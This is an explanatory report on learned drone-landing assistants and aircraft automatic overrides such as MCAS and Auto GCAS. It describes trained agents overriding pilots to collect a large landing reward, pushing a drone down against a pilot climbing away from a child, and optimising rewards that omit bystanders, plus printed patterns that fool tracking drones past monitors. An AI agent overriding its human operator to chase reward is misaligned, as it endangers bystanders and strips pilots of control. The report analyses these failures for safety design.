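Suppose a left pad and a right pad are equally likely at first, and the pilot pushes right three times. If the designer assumes that pilots push towards their intended pad 80% of the time, the probability of the right pad rises to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If the designer assumes 60%, the same three pushes give only 77%. The inferred probability of each goal therefore depends on how skilled the designer assumes the pilot is.

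Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. If "do not land" is missing from the list of goals, the system divides all the probability among the landing pads, even if the pilot keeps climbing.

An assistant that receives only the likeliest goal can't take into account how uncertain that guess is. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) criticises designs that separate goal inference from the choice of assistance, because they adapt poorly when the goal is very uncertain. If the pilot's goal is 55% likely to be the left pad and 45% likely to be the right, an agent that uses both numbers can hold its height until the pilot's steering makes the goal clear, while one that receives only "left" starts moving left. Vision-language models can propose goals in scenes nobody listed beforehand, but their top guess often switches back and forth,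 according to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*. A drone that followed each switch would keep changing direction between the pads.

The landing agents built by Backman, Kulić and Chung at Monash University have no explicit list of goals. Their networks learn to infer the pilot's goal implicitly from patterns in recent commands. In tests with 28 volunteers, the agent's commands stayed close to the pilot's when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the target. The two sets of commands diverged as the drone came closer and the pilot's goal became clearer, then converged again in the last 0.3 metres.

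An agent can still misread an early descent, because a pilot who misjudges depth gives the same commands as one who has decided to land in front of the platform. When those volunteers flew alone, 63% of their failed landings came down short of the platform because they misjudged depth, so an agent that pushes the drone forward during an early descent will usually be right.

The surrogate pilots made the second explanation almost invisible to the agent. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2021), in *Learning to Assist Drone Landings*, modelled a pilot's changing estimate of where the platform is like this:

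new estimate = old estimate + α·a/K_α + β·(G − old estimate)/K_β

Here a is the agent's command, α is the surrogate's willingness to follow the agent, β is its skill, G is the true target, and the two K values are scaling constants. The estimate can change during a landing, but G is fixed, so no surrogate decided partway through to land somewhere else. Some surrogates headed for a neighbouring platform first and then corrected themselves, so an agent trained with them learns that a pilot heading somewhere unexpected is probably mistaken.

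### A landing broken off because of a child

Suppose a drone is landing on a large outdoor pad using the Monash arbitration rule, which averages the pilot's and the agent's commands equally. The agent's training rewarded completed landings and included no people.

1. The drone is 2 metres above the pad. The pilot and the agent both request a descent at 0.4 metres per second.
2. A child 1.1 metres tall runs onto the pad. The pilot needs about a second to react, and the drone sinks to 1.6 metres.
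3. The pilot requests a climb at 0.6 metres per second. In training, every pilot this close to a pad wanted to land on it, so the agent treats the climb as an error and requests a descent at 0.8.
4. The average is a descent at 0.1. Two seconds later the drone is at 1.4 metres, 30 centimetres above the child's head. With the pilot flying alone it would be at 2.8 metres.
5. The pilot pulls harder and requests 1.0. The drone climbs, but only at 0.1 metres per second. If the pilot lets go instead, it descends at 0.4.

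Depth cameras measure shape, so the agent might register the child as an obstacle. But the Monash perception network learned to mark a spot as safe if all four legs fit there and the rest of the drone touches nothing, and a large pad with a child standing at its edge still has many such spots. IDA lets the agent override the pilot only if the agent's command is better for every listed goal, which would not help if all the listed goals were pads.

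Besides recognising the child, an agent could learn that pilots sometimes abandon landings for reasons its cameras can't detect, if some surrogate pilots did so at random during training. That would not be enough by itself, because real abandonments are rare. If pilots abandon one landing in 200 and novices climb by mistake in one of every 20 others, a climb signals a real change of plan only about 9% of the time (0.005 out of 0.055), and an agent that acts on the more likely explanation will still push the drone down. The agent also has to weigh how harmful each mistake would be, since obeying a mistaken climb wastes a few seconds of battery, while overruling a deliberate one could hit a child in the face with a propeller.

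### The Monash landing studies

The Monash team has tested three versions of its agent with volunteers. In the 2021 experiment, 33 people flew a simulated drone from a web browser with keyboard keys, each making 16 landings alone and 16 with the agent. In 2022, volunteers flew a real drone, and each made ten landings per condition. The task was harder in *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023), where volunteers also had to control the drone's heading and, in most missions, photograph one or two platforms before landing.

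| Study | Setting | Volunteers | Success alone | Success with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Simulated drone, five platforms in a row | 33 | 26.4% | 74.9% |
| 2022 | Real drone indoors, nine platforms | 28 | 51.4% | 98.2% |
| 2023 | Real drone indoors, nine platforms, heading within 20 degrees | 29 (10 flew alone) | 16.7% | 95.6% |

The table counts landings on the platform the experimenter had named. In 2022, the least successful volunteer with the agent landed correctly nine times out of ten, while the most successful volunteer without it did so eight times. The 2023 figure for flying alone is weaker evidence because it comes from ten people who returned the following week, although they had more practice by then.

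The 2021 study gives the clearest measurement of wrong guesses. The agent inferred the intended platform correctly in 79.3% of landings. With its help, pilots landed safely on any platform 93.8% of the time, but about 19% of assisted landings were safe and in the wrong place, compared with about 3% when pilots flew alone. The agent turned many crashes into successful landings, and many others into safe landings about four metres from where the pilot meant to be.

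Backman and colleagues looked at the three seconds before these wrong landings. In 68% of cases the volunteer was already trying to descend, often without realising which platform was below. In another 21% the volunteer did little or nothing while the agent flew to the wrong platform. The crash rate fell from 70.5% to 6.2%, and the researchers argue that a real pilot would prefer a safe landing in the wrong place to a crash, which is a fair argument as long as the wrong place is empty.

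### Why the agent forced landings

Volunteers in the first two studies objected when the agent landed for them. In the 2021 study, it did this whenever it was confident of the goal, and people disliked it even when the landing succeeded. In the 2022 study, 18% of volunteers complained about automatic landings close to a platform, and some said they had wanted to readjust the drone's position first. Another 18% thought the agent descended too fast.

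The 2021 reward had three parts: how close to the centre of the platform the drone landed, how much closer it got at each step once it was near, and the size of the agent's own command. The third part penalised large commands, but no part measured disagreement with the pilot, so a command that opposed the pilot received the same penalty as a helpful command of the same size. The system also ignored agent commands smaller than 0.25, so that the agent could hand back control by issuing a small command.

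In 2022 the team added a penalty for disagreement, but it was small compared with the reward for landing. Suppose the drone is hovering 0.3 metres above a platform and the pilot lets go of the stick to think. If the agent requests a descent at 0.6 metres per second, the drone sinks at 0.3 metres per second and lands one second later, after five steps. The disagreement penalty is 0.375 × 0.6 × 5, or about 1.1 points, and the penalty on vertical speed is at most 1.6. The reward for a safe landing is 5. If the agent waits for the pilot, discounting reduces the value of that reward, and the pilot might still drift off the platform and lose it. Backman and colleagues make the general point that an agent may stop deferring to the pilot to collect a large final reward that is only a few steps away.

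The 2023 design still gave the agent an incentive to override the pilot and land. The reward for a successful landing rose from 5 to 12 points, while the penalty for disagreement rose only from 0.375 to 0.45. But a landing now counted as successful only if the surrogate pilot's task at that platform was to land. The agent lost 12 points if it landed when the surrogate meant to take a photograph. In training, hovering low over a platform no longer always came before a landing, so the agent had to tell the two tasks apart.

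The agent could also turn on a green or red light on the drone. Some surrogates refused to descend until the green light had been on for several steps, so the agent had to signal to them that the drone was well placed and leave the descent to them. Nobody told the volunteers what the lights meant, but most worked it out quickly. On a scale from 0 to 4, their agreement with "I understood what the assistant wanted me to do" averaged 3.38 with the lights and 2.45 without.

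Volunteers in this study liked the automatic alignment of the drone's heading. Backman and colleagues conclude that people want to decide when to land but are happy to leave precise positioning to the agent. The lights, reward, network and task all changed between the two studies, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

### Surrogate pilots unlike real ones

The volunteers in the 2022 study varied far more than a simple surrogate pilot does. When they flew alone, their average requested speed ranged from 0.09 to 0.44 metres per second. The study compared two agents across 1,000 simulated landings. The first had trained with surrogates that differed only in skill and willingness to follow the agent. The second had trained with surrogates that also differed in speed and thumb movements, and that resisted when the agent disturbed their path. The first agent succeeded in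 81.6% of landings and the second in 96.4%. The test used surrogates like those the second agent had trained with, which favoured that agent, but real pilots also resist such disturbances.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* uses a surrogate that copies recorded human actions. This avoids hand-written rules but relies on people acting similarly with and without assistance.

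The Monash volunteers flew winding descents alone and much simpler ones with the agent. As they came to trust it, they flew faster and aimed less carefully, and their average landing error rose from 8 to 11 centimetres between the earlier and later assisted landings. Four of the five failed assisted landings were among the volunteers' last four. Recordings of people flying alone would not contain this behaviour, because the agent causes it.

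### Simulators, sensors and unvisited states

The 2022 agent performed almost as well on a real drone indoors as it had in the simulator. With a surrogate flying the real drone, 49 of 50 landings succeeded, and the average error grew by only 2.7 centimetres. However, motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position.

In 2023 the team took its new agent outdoors and replaced motion capture with a tracking camera on the drone. The first author flew 20 missions with the agent and 20 without. Landings succeeded 80% of the time with the agent and 45% without it. With the agent, 85% of photographs also succeeded. Indoors, both rates with the agent had been about 96%. The drone drifted and responded late outdoors, so it often did not fly at the velocity the agent requested. With only 20 assisted landings, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A novice might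 also have done worse than the first author, who helped build the system.

In a separate outdoor flight, the pilot deliberately tried to land on an obstacle, and the agent pushed upwards until the drone stopped descending. This was the right response to an unsafe landing, but a pilot with a failing battery and no flat ground might choose the same spot as the least bad option, and the agent could not distinguish the two cases.

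Training also doesn't cover every situation. For a comparison in simulation, the Monash team retrained the agent of Reddy and colleagues for drone landing. The agent failed to learn in randomly arranged rooms, so the team trained it only in the test layout. It then did badly with surrogates that flew over the platform before descending, a pattern missing from its training. Across three kinds of surrogate, the retrained agent landed an average of 0.33 metres from the centre, compared with 0.08 metres for the Monash agent. The team was comparing its own method with a rival, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

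Unfamiliar behaviour doesn't always cause failure. The 2023 volunteers approached platforms in four ways, including steering the drone like a car. The surrogates had not used all four, but success rates stayed around 96%.

### Bystanders missing from the reward

None of the three Monash reward functions includes a term for people near the drone, and the training scenes contained only platforms, walls and floors. An agent trained this way is not rewarded for avoiding a bystander, unless hitting one would also spoil the landing.

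No one has measured harm to bystanders from these agents, but the team did test the effect of an incomplete reward by retraining the 2022 agent several times in simulation, each time leaving out one part of the reward. Without the speed penalties, the agent still landed accurately but touched down too fast, and the success rate dropped more than after any other omission. Without the penalty for distance from the intended platform, the agent took unskilled surrogates to the wrong platform. In both cases it still did well on everything the reward counted, so an average landing score could look excellent while the omitted quantity got worse.

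A penalty for flying near people would help only if the cameras detect people reliably. Like the other reward terms, it would be only a soft constraint.

### Disturbed and manipulated camera images

Ordinary sensor faults can cause errors in a perception network. Real depth cameras leave gaps where they can't match points between images, while simulated ones normally don't. The Monash team trained one network on clean simulated pictures and another on pictures with artificial noise. On real images from the 2022 flights, the average depth error was 5.1 centimetres for the network trained on clean pictures and 3.5 for the one trained with noise. The first network's errors jumped wherever depth values were missing.

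Deliberate manipulation can have larger effects. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial drones that follow a person by camera, with no pilot steering. When the person carried a printed pattern, the tracking software locked onto an area smaller than the person's body. The software treated the smaller size as greater distance, so the drone flew closer. In ten flights per model, a DJI Neo came within crashing distance six times, a HoverAir eight times and a DJI Mini 4 Pro never. The Neo and HoverAir normally follow at about two metres, which leaves little room for error. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini has additional checks on its tracking.

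One defence compares the drone's movement with a prediction and raises an alarm when they disagree. The researchers found that it missed the manipulation at every setting they tried, including settings that raised an alarm during a normal flight. The manipulated track was smooth, and the drone moved consistently with it. These drones had no pilot command to alter, so the experiment did not directly test a landing assistant. But an assistant that judges distance from the apparent size of an object in one camera would have the same weakness.

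### Remedies and their limits

Varied training is the best-supported remedy. The Monash team varied textures, lighting, platform layouts, sensor noise and pilot behaviour, and the resulting agents worked in a real room they had never flown in. However, designers can only include variations they think of, and training on five hundred surface textures does not prepare an agent for encountering a child or assisting a pilot who has changed plans.

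An agent that estimates its uncertainty can intervene less when that uncertainty is high. But the 2021 agent landed by itself when its confidence was high, and it still inferred the wrong platform in about a fifth of landings. Even an agent that correctly identifies the platform with high confidence may be unable to hold the drone over it in wind.

Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs address part of this problem. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide them into three kinds and build one of each for a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing:

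- An operational-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the approved range of positions and angles. It cannot detect fog or blur, which change the picture but not the aircraft's position.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares each picture with the training pictures. Theirs measures brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and a statistic of visual complexity, and rejects pictures with extreme values.
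- An out-of-model-scope monitor compares activity inside the network with the activity that accompanied correct detections in training.

All three monitors could miss a child on the landing pad, because the aircraft is where it should be, the picture's brightness hardly changes, and the network still finds the landing area correctly. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide even to the network's own errors, since networks fail on some familiar pictures and succeed on some unfamiliar ones. The monitors can also reject good pictures. If the second monitor rejects the most extreme 1% on each of its four measures, it could reject up to 4% of ordinary pictures.

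Training data does not always match the approved conditions. Dario and colleagues checked an existing set of 12,212 training pictures against their stated approach limits, and only 64% fell within them.

Checking a network's internal features can reveal errors that are not visible in its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look normal and for which the network gives a confident position estimate, even though the internal features it normally relies on are missing. The paper proposes discarding these estimates. The agent then has to fly without a position from the camera, possibly a few metres above the ground.

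Language models might recognise the meaning of a scene. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) includes a monitor that looks for places along an air-taxi drone's planned path where the vehicle might fail. The monitor could in principle recognise that a child near a landing pad matters, which a brightness check could not. But it works from a list of objects found by the onboard detector, so it cannot take into account a child that the detector missed.

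The remaining option is to give control back to the pilot. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a method by Zurek and colleagues in which a robot checks whether any of the goals it has learned can explain the user's behaviour, and returns control when its confidence drops. This is the right response for the pilot avoiding the child, and it doesn't require the agent to detect the child.

Giving pilots full control when no known goal explains their commands fails when the pilot is confused. In the 2023 study, novices often lost track of which way the drone was facing and flew in the wrong direction before the agent had any evidence of their goal. The arena's automatic safety system intervened 119 times in 522 assisted missions, compared with once in the 2022 study. A lost novice's erratic commands and a sensible change of plan can both seem to fit no known goal, but only the pilot who has changed plans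 should get full control.

Returning full control to the pilot carries its own risk. The pilot in the hypothetical case was requesting a climb at 1.0 metre per second to get 0.1. If the agent suddenly withdraws, the commanded speed jumps tenfold without any movement of the stick. This is probably harmless when climbing in open air, but a pilot steering sideways against the agent beside a wall or a crowd would get the same jump. Fading the agent out over a second or two makes the change more gradual, but the agent keeps pushing towards the child during that time.

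## What earlier automatic overrides did in service

Learned assistants have hardly flown outside laboratories and test ranges, so the service record of automatic overrides comes from conventional systems, which follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some of these systems have pulled aircraft out of dives that would have killed the pilot. Another, on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

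### What MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled near a stall. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as a stall approaches. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the Lion Air flight 610 crash.

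MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle makes the nose tend to rise or fall. Pilots also adjust it with electric trim switches, mainly to avoid having to keep pulling or pushing the column. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second to push the aircraft's nose down. At low speed it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.

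The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. An engineer had fitted it the day before, and KNKT concluded that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated it.

Using the trim switches stopped MCAS but also reset it. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS began again and could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would always trim back to neutral. A pilot who reversed only 1.5 degrees each time would end every cycle one degree further nose-down. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation. KNKT lists leaving the switches alone as one of three ways to recover, along with trimming back completely and switching off electric trim.

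On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim the nose down even when the pilot was pulling back.

### The Lion Air flights

The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started as the nose wheel left the runway and continued for most of the flight. Messages appeared about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but none about disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended the angle-of-attack alert to be standard, but in the delivered software it worked only with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. MCAS was missing from the flight manuals and the training.

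KNKT's timeline shows 21 MCAS activations in a little over five minutes while the captain was flying. The captain trimmed nose-up after each one and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for and read the unreliable airspeed checklist, and air traffic control issued eight heading instructions. The captain then handed over control without mentioning the constant trimming.

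The aircraft crashed a minute later. The trim setting was 5.4 units when the first officer took over, and lower numbers mean more nose-down:

| MCAS nose-down command | First officer's nose-up trim | Trim setting after MCAS | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two inputs | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
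| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In total, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. The pull on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for a short two-handed pull.

Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. After 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, they turned off electric trim with the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. They had the advantage of a captain who had discussed the new sensor with an engineer before take-off and an airline pilot travelling on board who helped in the cockpit. Their defect report left out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them.

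### What Boeing had assumed about pilots

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four severity levels. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while the limit for the next level, "hazardous", is once in 10 million. Because of this classification, Boeing also did not have to trace the consequences of each component failure in detail.

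This classification relied on pilots easily recognising the movement and countering it with the column alone, then promptly trimming away the remaining force and following memorised procedures if necessary. Boeing used the official guidance that a crew responds within three seconds.

In 2012 Boeing ran simulator tests that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, with a limit of 0.6 degrees. The tests did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting instruments to deal with. In 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT found in its analysis that the simulator tests never let the stabiliser reach the new limit, although it also records, in its factual chapter, that Boeing evaluated the low-speed case in the simulator and rated it minor. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because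 they assumed pilots would trim each one out.

The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation, much as Boeing had assumed. But MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches, and for eight seconds the next time. Both Lion Air crews reacted quickly to the force on the column, but they either took minutes to understand where it came from or never did.

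KNKT argues that a single sensor was also too unreliable for a hazardous function. It estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, so one failure gives a rate of one per million sensor-hours, ten times the hazardous limit. An estimate based on one failure is very uncertain, though. Across the 737 fleet, Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, roughly at the limit. The stronger objection to the single sensor is therefore that aviation rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however rare it is.

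### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and the redesign

The second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 with 157 people aboard (Albright, 2019, *Case Study Lion Air 610*), also after false angle-of-attack data. Boeing had by then sent airlines a bulletin directing pilots to the cutout switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the switches but could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, because the aircraft was flying fast and was already far out of trim. The switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but left it where MCAS had put it. Electric trim later came back into use, and one more automatic nose-down command followed.

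Authorities around the world grounded the MAX that month. The changes Boeing described to KNKT address the main faults directly:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract.
- An alert shows when the sensors disagree, and the manuals and training cover MCAS.

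The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

Albright, who writes for other pilots, worries that blaming Boeing and the regulator will obscure the need for better pilot training. KNKT's findings partly support this concern. The nine contributing factors it lists include poor crew coordination and manual flying, and similar weaknesses appeared in the first officer's training records. But training can't prepare a pilot for a function that the manuals omit. Even the crew that recovered needed almost four minutes, and an override that depends on pilots responding better than average will eventually fail when a pilot's response is only average.

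### Qantas Flight 72

Airbus airliners have used flight-envelope protection since the 1980s, which limits bank, pitch and how close the aircraft can come to a stall. Some of these protections depend on angle-of-attack data, and in October 2008 false data triggered one on a Qantas A330 cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean.

Unlike MCAS, this system compared angle-of-attack values from three sources. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the flight computers normally averaged the first two values. If either differed significantly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. A single false spike therefore did no harm, but one of the three units kept producing them. When a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the remembered value,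 they accepted it as real.

The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds. The autopilot had already disconnected, and the captain, flying by hand, pulled back immediately. The aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it dropped 150 feet. It pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

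The crew had no clear indication of the cause. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, though the aircraft was not close to stalling or overspeeding, and no message before the first upset indicated a problem with the flight controls. The crew couldn't silence the constant alarms, which seriously distracted them. After the second upset, they received a message that the flight-envelope protections were no longer available. The captain then flew the aircraft by hand to an airfield at Learmonth.

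The ATSB found no earlier case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. It judged the effect hazardous but not catastrophic. One event in 28 million hours is within the limit for a hazardous failure, so the system met its safety target even though the event injured more than a hundred people. Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw.

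Investigators traced many of the spikes to a processor that had attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but they never established what triggered the error. Airbus was still able to correct the flight computers by redesigning the algorithm so that false data from any one of the three units no longer affects it (ATSB, 2011).

Comparing sensors protects against one faulty sensor, but not against several that fail in the same way. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position during the climb. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the correct sensor and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. The crew later stopped the fault by switching off some of the units that supplied the false data.

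### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best argument for automatic overrides comes from the F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths. Hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their sense of which way is up. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the aircraft has to act by itself.

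The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system completely overrides the pilot's commands, rolls the aircraft to wings-level and pulls up.

The calculation lets the system wait until very late to intervene. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll level and then pulls 5 g, it loses 100 metres during the roll and about another 135 during the pull-up. The system therefore needs to act at roughly 235 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's position. At 400 metres it can still leave the pilot in control, although the aircraft is only four seconds from the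 ground.

The designers chose this timing because pilots fly low on purpose. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because an unnecessary pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft in the formation or spoil an attack, and because pilots switch off equipment that interferes with their work. In flight tests, pilots considered an intervention a nuisance if they still had more than about a second and a half to start their own recovery. The system is therefore designed to act only after an alert pilot would have acted.

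The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving at least ten pilots. The Air Force released cockpit video of a 2016 case in which a student blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called for a recovery before the system pulled the student's diving aircraft up.

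Each of these saves is convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed. But the number of saves doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out false pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The system can't avoid a mast that is missing from its map, and a pull-up doesn't help an aircraft that is flying too slowly to climb.

### Garmin's emergency landing system

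Garmin says its Autoland system, which takes over from a pilot who has stopped flying, was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

Early news reports described an incapacitated pilot, based on the system's automated radio message. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They could have disconnected the system but chose to leave it on, citing icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure.

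The landing shows that Autoland can fly a real aircraft to a runway without help, but not that it has saved a life. Its assessment of the pilots was wrong, but the error did little harm because a mistaken activation leads to a landing at a suitable airport, and the pilots can cancel Autoland with the autopilot disconnect button.

### Comparing the four systems

| | MCAS as first delivered | A330 protection in 2008 | Auto GCAS | Garmin Autoland |
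|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the override | One of two angle-of-attack sensors | Three units, compared with each other | Terrain map and the aircraft's own position and motion | Satellite navigation, other flight sensors and an airport database |
| Limit on authority | 2.5 degrees per activation at low speed, repeatable | Full control of pitch | One fixed manoeuvre | Full control until the aircraft stops |
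| How the pilot ends it | Trim switches pause it, cutout switches stop it | No immediate way; the sidestick had no effect for about two seconds | A switch on the control stick | Autopilot disconnect button |
| What the pilot knows | Nothing about MCAS | Many false warnings | Marks on the head-up display converge before a pull-up | Screens and a recorded voice explain what is happening |
| Cost of a false intervention | Two crashes, 346 deaths | 119 injuries | An abrupt pull-up, possibly near other aircraft | An unnecessary emergency landing |

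Systems with more authority were not more dangerous. Autoland has the most authority, and MCAS had some of the least in any single activation. The combined effect of a system's activations mattered more than the size of each one. MCAS could make its small adjustment repeatedly, while Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

Sensor redundancy doesn't explain the whole difference either, since the A330 had three sources of sensor data and still pitched down. The false command lasted less than two seconds and came at 37,000 feet. The same command shortly before landing could have been much worse.

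The systems differ most clearly in what happens when they are wrong. Auto GCAS makes the aircraft climb and Autoland takes it to a runway, both of which are usually safe. MCAS and the A330's protection pushed the nose down, which is correct in a real stall but dangerous if the reading is false and the aircraft is near the ground.

### What carries over to learned agents

False data can cause a trained network to give wrong commands as easily as it did MCAS. Uzun and Yildiz attribute the MAX accidents to a fixed share of authority combined with faulty sensor data. The Monash landing drone also gives its agent a fixed share, because it averages the pilot's and the agent's commands equally. If the drone's position measurement drifted, the agent would steer towards the wrong place and still have half of the authority.

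Small corrections can also add up with learned agents, as they did with earlier automatic overrides. Several of the arbitration rules for these agents limit the average size or frequency of corrections, but neither limit controls their sum. Even a correction of 0.1 metres per second moves a drone three metres in 30 seconds if it always points the same way. A pilot who corrects only part of the drift each time is in much the same position as the first officer of flight 610.

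Boeing assumed a pilot who would react within three seconds and trim fully. Like the surrogate pilot used in training, this assumed pilot stood in for people who had not been observed in the failure that matters. Boeing was misled because it tested the intervention alone, without the sensor failure and the alarms that come with it. Tests of a learned assistant should therefore include failing sensors and all the resulting alarms.

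The reassuring parts of the service record apply much less well to learned assistants. Investigators could trace the MCAS activations to a rule with a handful of inputs, and Airbus could repair one algorithm without changing how the aircraft otherwise flew. Retraining a network to remove one fault can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, so evidence gathered before the change may no longer apply. No learned assistant has a record comparable to the 28 million flight hours of the A330's flight computers, and most have flown for hours at best.

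Auto GCAS also has an easier problem than a landing assistant does. Like obstacle avoidance on a camera drone, it doesn't need to know the pilot's destination, and it can leave the pilot's commands unchanged for nearly the whole flight. A landing assistant may change the command several times a second. Even if each change were as reliable as an Auto GCAS decision to pull up, the assistant would make far more of them, close to the ground, where the pilot has the least time to correct a mistake.

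## How pilots respond to an agent that intervenes

Once an agent starts intervening, pilots change how they fly, and the agent then reacts to the changed commands. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) traces a version of this problem back to the Wright brothers, long before aircraft had computers. It is usually called pilot-induced oscillation, although the council's expert committee disliked the name because most severe cases come from the aircraft's design.

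### How a correction becomes an oscillation

Suppose a pilot wants to hold a drone over a spot, and an agent that is unsure of the goal damps every movement.

1. The pilot pushes the stick left, and the drone moves a third as fast as usual.
2. The pilot pushes three times as hard, which restores the usual speed.
3. If the agent treats large commands near a landing pad as errors, it now opposes the pilot more strongly, and the pilot pushes harder still. Both can end up near their maximum commands while the drone hardly moves.
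4. The agent revises its guess and stops opposing, or the pilot switches it off. The exaggerated command now reaches the motors in full.
5. The pilot notices after a delay, when the drone has already passed the spot, and reverses just as hard.

The second step is ordinary skilled behaviour. In the crossover model, a standard description of human control, pilots adapt so that, whatever the aircraft, the speed of correction is proportional to the error they saw a moment earlier, according to the National Research Council. The ratio of that speed to the error is the gain.

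For a rough illustration, put the drone one metre to the right of the spot. Every half second it moves by the gain times the distance that the pilot saw half a second before:

new position = current position − gain × position half a second ago

If a pilot with a normal gain of 0.4 triples their stick movements to overcome the agent, their gain is 1.2 as soon as the agent withdraws.

| Time (seconds) | Position with gain 0.4 (metres) | Position with gain 1.2 (metres) |
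|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.04 | −1.16 |
| 2.0 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | −0.10 | 1.91 |
| 3.0 | −0.06 | 1.29 |

At the normal gain, the drone overshoots by 12 centimetres and settles. At a gain of 1.2, its swings keep growing, as they do in this loop at any gain above 1. Without the delay, the drone would overshoot by 20 centimetres at a gain of 1.2 and then settle. The agent can also cause growing swings by helping the pilot. If pilot and agent each correct the same error with a gain of 0.6, which would be stable for either alone, and the system adds their commands, the combined gain is 1.2.

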